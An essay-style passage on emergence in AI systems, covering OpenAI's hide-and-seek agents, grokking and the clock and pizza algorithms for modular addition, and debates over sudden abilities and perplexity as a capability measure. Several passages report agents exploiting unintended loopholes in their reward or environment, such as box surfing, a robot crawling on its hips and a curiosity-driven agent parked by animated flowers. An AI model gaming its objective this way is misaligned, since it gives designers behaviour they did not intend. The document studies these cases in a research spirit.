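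In a stronger sense, the instructions as a whole determined that surfing would appear, as they do with any program's behaviour. But the physics code alone did not make surfing worthwhile. It became worthwhile only once the hiders had also learned, through training, to shut themselves in and lock the ramps away.

The rules did not mention surfing, and the people who wrote them didn't foresee it. In its post about the experiment, OpenAI acknowledged strategies "we did not know our environment supported". This ignorance differs from the kind in Life, where the question about the R-pentomino is obvious and only the answer is hard to get. With surfing, the hard part was thinking of the question. An engineer who wondered whether an agent could move a box while standing on it could have worked out the answer from the movement code in a few minutes.

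One can derive the *possibility* of surfing without a simulation, so it is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. A much better candidate is the fact that the agents would learn to surf in training, and would need hundreds of millions of games to do so, because nobody has a way to work that out without training them.

Dharna and colleagues suggest that designers miss such questions because they assume a program will approach a task roughly as a person would, and so leave unstated the constraints a person would respect anyway. In one of their examples, a task for a simulated humanoid robot normally restarts whenever the robot's torso drops too low. One group removed that condition and ran an algorithm that searched for as many ways of moving as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had thought a value of zero was impossible. The robot fell over at once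 and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its feet off the ground almost all the time. The restart condition had looked like a way to save computing time, but it had also ruled out a whole family of gaits.

### What changed when the instructions changed

Hide-and-seek had a similar history. Dharna and colleagues report that in early versions the arena had no boundary, so the hiders always won by picking up a wall, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and running backwards forever. The researchers added outer walls and the penalty for leaving the play area. The six strategies therefore appeared after the researchers had rewritten the instructions to prevent a result they disliked. They chose not to prevent surfing, which also shaped the published list.

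Baker and colleagues also got different numbers of stages (six, four or only two) depending on how much the set-up varied from one game to the next. In one variant of the game, the agents surprised them by trapping the seekers.

The training procedure also made a difference. OpenAI varied the batch size, which is how much experience each update of the agents' networks draws on. With the two smallest sizes, the agents never learned to lock the ramps away within the allotted number of games. The goal and the physics were the same as in the successful runs, so this fourth strategy doesn't follow from them alone.

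The researchers also trained some agents with a reward for curiosity instead of competition. The program counted how often the agents had visited each state and rewarded them for reaching rare ones. In the simplest version, the count covered only the positions of the boxes, which gave the agents a direct incentive to move boxes to new places that the hide-and-seek agents never had. The agents did move the boxes, but seemingly without direction, and their behaviour did not centre on building shelters. When the count covered everything an agent could observe, the agents interacted with the objects even less meaningfully.

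This is good evidence that boxes and ramps don't produce shelters by themselves. It is weaker evidence for competition in particular, because the comparison both removes the opponents and changes the reward. Curiosity rewards also have their own problems. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the video game *Pokémon Red* that received a reward whenever the screen looked new. It stayed in the starting town beside some animated flowers and water, which kept producing slightly different pictures. After its programmer raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent went exploring. A comparison with one kind of curiosity reward therefore can't show that no other reward would produce shelters.

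Finally, the researchers tested whether the agents had learned something they could use elsewhere. They gave the trained agents new tasks in the same kind of world and compared them with agents trained on curiosity and agents starting from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did better on many of the tasks, but they did not learn drastically faster. OpenAI's explanation is that their skills were "entangled" with the original game and so hard to adapt from a few examples.

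"The hiders build shelters" is a good summary of what happens in the arena, and it predicts what they will do in the next game. If the hiders were people, we would also expect them to be able to build a shelter somewhere else when asked. The transfer tests give little support for expecting this of the agents.

### The tools or the competition

These results can be read as training assembling behaviour from parts the designers supplied. Anyone who puts ramps, movable boxes and a lock action into a game of hide-and-seek has practically listed the strategies already, since there isn't much else to do with a ramp. The researchers did expect the first four strategies, because they had chosen the objects.

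Alternatively, the researchers may have supplied a space of possibilities far larger than they could survey, and competition selected strategies from it. This better explains box surfing, which nobody had built in, and the order in which the strategies appeared. It also fits the finding that agents driven by curiosity did not build shelters from the same parts.

Racing drones provide a cleaner comparison than the one with curiosity. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of drones in simulation with 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. The drones received small penalties for crashing and for abrupt manoeuvres, but no reward for overtaking or blocking. They learned to do both. In one real race, the leading drone took a gate wide and forced its rival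 into the frame. The drones also took fewer risks after an opponent crashed, when their top speed fell from 9.9 to 8.7 metres per second.

The researchers then trained a drone with the same reward but no opponent. On the harder track with obstacles, it completed none of its fifty three-lap runs. The drone trained in competition won an average of 91 percent of its simulated races against this drone and two other alternatives. On the easier track without obstacles, the competition-trained drone beat the solo-trained one only 62 percent of the time, which the researchers attribute largely to collisions and erratic flying by its opponents.

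Competition made a large difference here. But a drone flying alone is presumably always in the lead, so it would collect 10 points at every gate however slowly it flew. Removing its opponents therefore changes what it is rewarded for, even though the reward is worded the same way in both conditions.

The same probably goes for hide-and-seek, where reward, tools and opponents seem to work like the lamp's switches in series.

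Under a different reward, agents did little with the same objects. The view that the designers supplied the strategies doesn't explain this, though it does explain why people could guess the first four.

Pretrained models have since developed the same strategies in *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which used a version of the game with one hider and one seeker. The agents saw only rendered images, acted by writing short programs, and wrote down lessons after every round of five games. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 and seekers were using ramps by round 10, which is about 50 games, compared with 100 million for the 2019 agents. The researchers warn against using these figures to compare efficiency, because their agents already knew about ramps and walls from their training data, while the 2019 agents had to discover everything. Someone who saw only the finished shelters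 could not tell whether the agents had started with that knowledge.

### Can anyone predict the next strategy?

*What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) examines how much players' preferences alone can predict about a common family of learning methods in games with a finite list of actions. Here, preferences show which switches would benefit the player making them, for every combination of actions, but not by how much. This information is enough to rule out many outcomes, because if learning settles stably on some set of outcomes, no player can gain by switching alone from a combination of actions inside the set to one outside it.

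The reverse does not hold. The paper constructs a three-player game with a set of outcomes that no player has a reason to leave, yet learning moves away from it. In such cases the exact sizes of the payoffs matter, so two designers whose rewards rank every outcome identically could still get different behaviour.

Learning may often not settle at all. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) describes earlier work on two players repeatedly playing a game with many actions and randomly drawn payoffs. Learning stayed chaotic and unpredictable over a large range of such games, and chaos was even more common with more players. These results are a reason for caution about hide-and-seek, but they may not apply to it, because it is not a random game and its strategies did come in a recognisable order. It is also much harder to analyse than these random games, because nobody can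 list its strategies in advance.

New opponents can make an agent fail even after training has finished. In real flights, Pasumarti and colleagues' competitively trained drone raced a rival that flew badly, lost to everyone else, and flew unlike anything the drone had met before. All three races ended in draws because the better drone kept crashing, twice when it had a clear lead.

The score between the two sides also doesn't necessarily show how their play is changing. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two agents trained against each other, and each kept winning about half of their games. Over 4,000 of those games, one agent's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5 to 21.6 percent, because both agents had specialised in beating each other.

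The most encouraging result for prediction comes from Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write programs that had to beat all their predecessors, and repeated this in 96 independent runs. The programs from different runs converged weakly in behaviour, but their code stayed as varied as before. Someone could therefore have predicted the general direction of a new run, but not the program it would produce.

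Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict from a program's code alone how many of 317 human-written opponents it would beat or tie. Their statistical model accounted for about 46 percent of the variation between programs, although small changes in code can completely change a battle. They suggest that better predictors might challenge the belief that complex systems can't be predicted without running them. But they trained the model on the results of a great many simulated battles, much as Schmickl fitted the population equation for Life to runs already made. It can save someone from running a new program only because earlier ones were run. It also predicts only a score, from which OpenAI's researchers could not have learned that the seekers were about to climb onto the boxes.

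## A small network that learns to add: finding the rule nobody wrote

Anyone watching the hide-and-seek arena can see the hiders build a shelter, but someone watching a network add numbers sees only correct answers, which quite different methods could produce. To find out which method the network learned, researchers have to examine its internal workings.

A neural network is made of simple units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. In the networks described here, it outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1 and −0.5, for example, a unit outputs 0.5. The weights start out random. A training program feeds in examples and computes a *loss*, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss,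 and repeats this process thousands of times.

People write the architecture (how many units the network has and how they connect), the loss, the rule for updating the weights, the training examples, and the procedure that draws the random starting weights. Training then produces the final weights from these, without anyone writing them.

### From memorising to adding

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers from 0 to 112 *modulo 113*, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was a transformer, like today's language models, but with only one layer. It had four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, followed by 512 neurons. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input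 indicated that 5 comes after 4.

The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They also used *weight decay*, which repeatedly shrinks all the weights a little, so weights stay large only if they keep lowering the loss.

The network soon got every training sum right but still got most unseen sums wrong, because it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed for thousands of further passes through the data, then climbed to nearly 100 percent after around 10,000 passes. Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and named them *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues saw the same jump with five different sets of random starting weights.

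The loss didn't require the network to generalise, because it covered only the training pairs, which a network that had memorised them already got right. But without weight decay or something similar, the networks never went from memorising to generalising, and with enough training pairs they generalised without a delay. By a counterfactual test, the change is therefore partly due to a line of training code that has nothing to do with addition.

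### Adding on a clock

The method the researchers found in the weights is easiest to see on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 7 gives 3. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The two angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3.

A network can represent an angle by two numbers, its cosine and its sine. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

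cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 8 and 7, the cosines are −0.5 and −0.87 and the sines are −0.87 and −0.5. The identities give 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90°.

The network turns an angle into an answer by scoring every candidate by the cosine of the difference between the candidate's angle and the sum's angle. The right answer, 3, scores 1, and its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87. On a clock with 113 numbers, the neighbours would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer.

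A second clock with its numbers in a different order solves this. Suppose each hour moves the hand by 150° instead of 30°. The angles for 8 and 7 still add up to the angle for 3, but the numbers next to 3 are now 8 and 10.

| Candidate | Score on ordinary clock | Score on second clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

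The remaining candidates score 0 or less. The two waves of scores agree fully only at the right answer.

For the real task, clock number k places the number a at the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and 2π is a full turn. Each candidate c gets the sum, over all the clocks, of

cos(w(a + b − c))

Nanda and colleagues' network mainly used five clocks, or frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), although the instructions contained no circles, sines or cosines. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

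### Testing the explanation by removal

The researchers removed or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss again to test whether the regular patterns in the weights helped produce the answers or were just a by-product.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. When the researchers removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by only 3 percent and the accuracy stayed the same. Finally, they blocked the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) through which the neurons affected the output. The network then did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

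This is unusually strong evidence for an explanation of a neural network, and it shows that the network relies almost entirely on the five frequencies. It is weaker evidence about how the network combines them, because another method could use the same five frequencies and fail in the same way without them.

### Could anyone have seen the jump coming?

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how the method had developed during training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while the visible behaviour seems stuck:

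- *Restricted loss* keeps only the five frequencies in the output. It falls as the clock method starts to work.
- *Excluded loss* removes the five frequencies and keeps everything else, using only the training pairs. It rises as the network comes to depend on the clock method even for sums it had memorised.

| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs, and the five frequencies play no part | mostly wrong |
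| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall | still mostly wrong |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay clears away the memorised answers | suddenly right |

So the network had largely built its method well before the jump, which came when the leftovers of memorising disappeared. Someone following these two measures would have known that the network was changing steadily while its test results stayed flat.

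But nobody could have followed them at the time, because the researchers learned which five frequencies to watch only by analysing the finished network. They also wrote that they could not predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, nearly all such demonstrations still have this weakness, because researchers study the completed mechanism and then look for traces of it in earlier saved copies of the network.

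*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) needs less hindsight, because it tracks a signal based on how the loss changes around the current weights, which doesn't require knowing the network's final method. The signal was detectable in 11 of 12 training runs that grokked, and it always came before the jump. In the slowest runs, it appeared after only 2.6 percent of the time to the jump. The result would be more useful with a large set of runs that never grok, to show how often the signal gives a false alarm.

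Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, paid much more attention to false alarms. Howe studied *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. For example, after A B C, a network that sees A B again should predict C. Small transformers tend to acquire this ability abruptly, and it depends on an attention head that looks back at the previous symbol. Howe trained 30 networks that differed only in their random seeds. The head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, and Howe used this to predict a 300-step window for each run in which the ability would appear. It appeared within the window in all 15 runs kept aside for testing. With the rule fixed in advance, it also did so in 19 of 20 runs on two new set-ups.

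Howe then invented a language in which looking at the previous symbol was useful for reasons other than induction. In ten runs where induction could not develop, the alarm went off every time. Requiring an early behavioural sign as well removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, more than doubled the warning time, so Howe stopped using a fixed number of steps and instead placed the warning at about 84 percent of the way to the event.

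This is a real forecast, but it arrives when most of the waiting is over, so researchers still have to run the system. It also covers only small networks and abilities whose precursors are already known. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the numerical findings about grokking apply to training large language models, whose sudden gains raise further measurement problems.

### The clock and the pizza

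In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that training on modular addition often doesn't lead to a clock, despite what the results so far suggest. They trained one network with ordinary attention and another with attention fixed to weight every position equally, both to add modulo 59. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and learned to add, but the researchers concluded that only the one with ordinary attention added angles.

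In the other network, they found what they called the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead. On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 8 and 7 lies in the direction of half past seven, and the point halfway between 1 and 2 lies in the direction of half past one. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, as are the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 3. The network only has to identify the line, regardless of which side of the centre the midpoint is on. This takes an absolute value, which ordinary units compute easily, whereas adding angles takes multiplication, which attention can provide.

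The Pizza method has a weak spot. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the answers are 10 and 12. In general, the score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Here too, other circles that arrange the numbers in different orders can compensate. When Zhong and colleagues cut the Pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 percent. The clock network with three circles got all of them right.

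They then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Weak attention led to the pizza method and strong attention to the clock method, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock method. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clean circles, and among networks with two to four layers, roughly one in ten did. The researchers left most of these other solutions unexplained.

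In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the central contrast between clock and pizza networks. Across hundreds of trained networks, they grouped the neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. They also downloaded a clock network and a pizza network from the 2023 study. In both, the activity going into the neurons formed the same flat disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. The supposed clock network also showed the dependence on the distance between the two inputs that Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of a pizza network. The 2025 paper concludes that a pure clock network is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

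If the newer study is right, Nanda and colleagues identified the correct frequencies and output formula but were probably wrong about a step in the middle. The removal tests could not have ruled this out, since both methods depend on the same frequencies. But the newer study doesn't show that the networks are identical, because small differences between the two designs remained statistically detectable and the two networks cut down to three circles performed differently.

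Part of the disagreement is over what counts as the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. The paper argues that all these networks follow one recipe, which resembles a classical theorem about remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a trained network picks out a rough group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. The clock and the pizza are the same algorithm at this level, though their individual operations may differ.

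### What the instructions settle

People trained the network to add, which explains its answers but not its method. Because adding was the rewarded behaviour, the emergent part is the use of frequencies, which no single unit could carry out and no instruction mentions. The sums to be learned don't require this method, since a memorising network gets the training pairs right in a different way, and so do the non-circular networks for all pairs.

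However, the sums are only some of the inputs to training. The others include the random starting weights and the architecture, which people write. Zhong and colleagues changed one part of the architecture, the attention. As with Smallville, repeating the same computation from the same inputs would give the same result, so the fact that networks learn different methods for the same task is not evidence that anything is missing from the full set of causes.

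Each neuron's starting weights contain a random mixture of all the frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified two-layer network that these frequencies grow at different rates, and that the one with the best combination of initial size and alignment between input and output weights comes to dominate. In that simplified case, one could predict a neuron's final frequency from its starting weights without training the network, so the outcome is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

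In their experiments with a network of 512 neurons trained on every sum modulo 23, the random draw determined which frequency each neuron got. It didn't affect the overall pattern, in which the neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies.

It is less clear whether the starting weights count as *instructions*. A person writes the code that draws them at random, and perhaps a seed that makes the draw repeatable, but normally nobody knows what a particular draw will lead to. It would be odd to say the programmer had asked for frequency 14. The method follows from the instructions plus a set of random numbers, and people who say it follows from "the instructions" have usually included those numbers without mentioning it.

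### How far this reaches in large models

Language models also do arithmetic, although people train them mainly on text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line. They propose that the models add by the Clock algorithm, and support this by changing the internal representations and observing the effects. Given the findings about the Clock algorithm in small networks, the claim about the helix is probably more reliable than the claim about how the models add.

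*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly continued with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital.

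To find out, the researchers built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. In this approximation, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an intermediate step about the state affected the answer, though they also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside it.

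They report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Even in those, they captured only a small fraction of what goes on in the model. The approximation doesn't reproduce the model exactly, and it takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. Nanda and colleagues could check their explanation against all 12,769 possible inputs, but nobody can do that for a language model, because the number of possible prompts has no practical limit.

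There may also be more than one successful explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) points to a growing number of findings that different sets of components in a model can produce equivalent behaviour. Swapping Texas for California shows that one route matters, but another may be able to take over, as with the lamp whose switches are wired side by side.

Researchers can sometimes trace a large model's behaviour to its instructions without understanding the mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe a project that filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. But changes to the data can also have unintended effects. In another study, deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of the personal information that remained.

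## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger language models

Researchers compare language models by scoring their answers to test questions. In the early 2020s, they found that some scores stayed near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply in larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

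This definition is based on comparing models of different sizes, not on how the components of any one model interact. The small network that adds numbers on several clocks uses a method that no single unit could carry out, but its ability to add isn't emergent in this sense, because a tiny model has it. Conversely, an ability could meet the 2022 definition regardless of how the model works internally.

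### Two jumps from 2022

One test consisted of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, with two worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion weights, more than five times the size. The size at which an ability appears is therefore not fixed, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged. They expected that better training data, for example, could lower it.

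In another test, Word in Context, the model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the cause was its architecture or its training goal of predicting the next word, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, beat chance with 540 billion weights and about eight times GPT-3's training compute (the arithmetic done in training). GPT-3's developers had misjudged what a larger model of the same kind would do, even though they knew GPT-3's instructions as well as anyone.

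### When every step has to be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer takes five steps and counts as correct only if all five are right. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵.

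| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% |

From the first row to the last, a model's average number of correct steps almost doubles, but the model gets about 25 times as many whole answers right.

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token (a word, part of a word or a digit) falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows, for example as (N/c)^α with α negative. The chance p of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), which rises as the loss falls, and the chance of getting L tokens right is p^L. This treats errors as independent, which they admit isn't really true, but the resulting curves look much like the published jumps.

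Small test sets make the jumps look sharper. A model that gets each of five digits right 20 percent of the time gets the whole number right about once in 3,125 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic questions for the GPT-3 family and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also had only four model sizes. The two largest had 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, and with no models in between, even a gradual improvement can look like a jump.

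They then scored the same arithmetic answers by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them. Performance on this measure improved smoothly with model size. Whole-answer accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues' own list fits this pattern, since GPT-3 could do three-digit sums at 13 billion weights but four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion.

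### Which measures produced the jumps

Most of the claimed jumps in ability came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred measures. Two measures accounted for more than 92 percent of the jumps in a list that Wei had compiled by hand. One gives credit only if the output matches the right answer exactly. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option.

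This count is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't adjust for how often BIG-Bench uses each measure. If most of its tests used those two, most of the jumps would appear under them even if the measures didn't cause the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's score had jumped at larger model sizes and rescored them with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the probabilities the model assigns and the correct answer. The jumps disappeared under this measure. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right option from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the multiple-choice grade from 0 to 1, but only reduces the squared gap from 0.26 to 0.24.

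The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of various sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted how many images a network reconstructed with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score rose sharply at a certain size. They produced a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving a network credit only if it classified every image in a set correctly.

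These experiments show that a measure can create a jump by itself, but not that every reported jump arose this way. The researchers say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also could not query some of the models with claimed jumps, including PaLM, so they did not test Word in Context.

### What survives the objection

One reply is that people usually need the whole answer. If a sum comes to 52,345, the answers 52,346 and 92,345 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 40,000. A measure that counts wrong digits gives them the same score, and neither would be acceptable for a bank transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure may depend on human preferences, and say they knew of no studies on whether human judgement has thresholds.

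I would not call the rise from 3 to 77 percent an illusion, because the model at 77 percent is useful for something the earlier one wasn't.

But anyone who knew how the chance of success at each step improved could have calculated it in advance. The objection therefore weakens the claim that these abilities are unpredictable more than it weakens the claim that they are new.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They warned that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual improvement, but called this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to complete. The LaMDA result resolves this objection for some tasks.

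The choice of measure doesn't explain every apparently sudden gain in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models saved at different points in training on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They scored the models by accuracy, by the probability assigned to the right option and by the Brier score. All three measures stayed flat until the training loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

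The new definition uses loss, which has the advantage of reflecting both a model's size and how long it has trained. But researchers find the threshold by looking at models that have already crossed it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, which the mathematical form of the measure can't settle.

Sudden changes also occur within the training of a single model, as with grokking. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary range, shifted abruptly at the same time, which makes it harder to attribute the suddenness to one badly chosen measure. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of size, since a model could change suddenly during training while finished models improved gradually with size.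 *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested.

### More than a surprise

Schaeffer summed up the 2023 result for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, by saying there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The experiments didn't test that idea, because they compared the scores of whole models without examining the parts of any model.

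*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, takes its definition of emergence from the study of complex systems. In that field, a property is emergent when a few large-scale variables can replace a detailed description of the mechanism, which is close to Shalizi's standard. A sudden jump in test scores is not evidence for emergence in this sense, nor is a smooth curve evidence against it. By this definition, the five frequencies inside the network that learned to add are a better candidate for emergence than GPT-3's arithmetic scores, because they replace a description of hundreds of neurons.

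### Forecasting an ability before training the model

Developers can forecast loss well. Wei and colleagues cite curves that relate it to training compute over more than seven orders of magnitude. Using a loss forecast to predict what a model will be able to do is much harder. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they couldn't use this improvement to predict the model size at which scores would jump.

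*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on Korean questions that take several steps to solve. Scores on whole answers were near zero for most of the models and then rose suddenly. The researchers fitted a regression to the smaller models, leaving out the top five performers, and used it to predict how well the larger ones would do at each step. The predictions were accurate for every intermediate step but failed for the last one, which in one set of questions was a simple division.

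The researchers suspect that errors accumulate, and that breaking the task into smaller steps would make the trend smooth. This is plausible, since division is not generally considered the hard part, but they present it as a hypothesis. For a forecaster, mispredicting the last step is the most serious error, because the answer depends on that step.

Snell and colleagues used another method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models further training on examples of a task, and found that the jump then appeared in less capable models than before. They measured how far it moved with different amounts of this training, and used the trend to estimate when models without it would make the jump. On four standard tests, they could in some cases accurately predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That range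 is too short to have predicted PaLM's success at Word in Context from GPT-3, because PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a proposal by Caballero and others that performance follows a power law whose slope changes at certain points, called breaks. If a break lies beyond the largest model anyone has trained, a curve fitted to smaller models may not predict it. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities might appear abruptly for this reason, while others only seem to because of how performance is measured.

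### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a common measure for the industry in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that most techniques for building AI systems use intelligence that comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text. It is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token.

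OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 options per token for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the last model.

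This small gain compounds in the same way as the five steps, making the exact text of a 20-token passage about 100 times as probable. This doesn't mean the model is 100 times as likely to solve a problem, because a correct solution can be worded in many ways.

OpenAI matched these abilities to levels of loss after training the models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at the next levels, around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not say which capabilities, so the prediction is hard to get wrong.

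Pachocki also suggested that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan also objected that laboratories could game a limit on loss, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

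*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind the first objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines results from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

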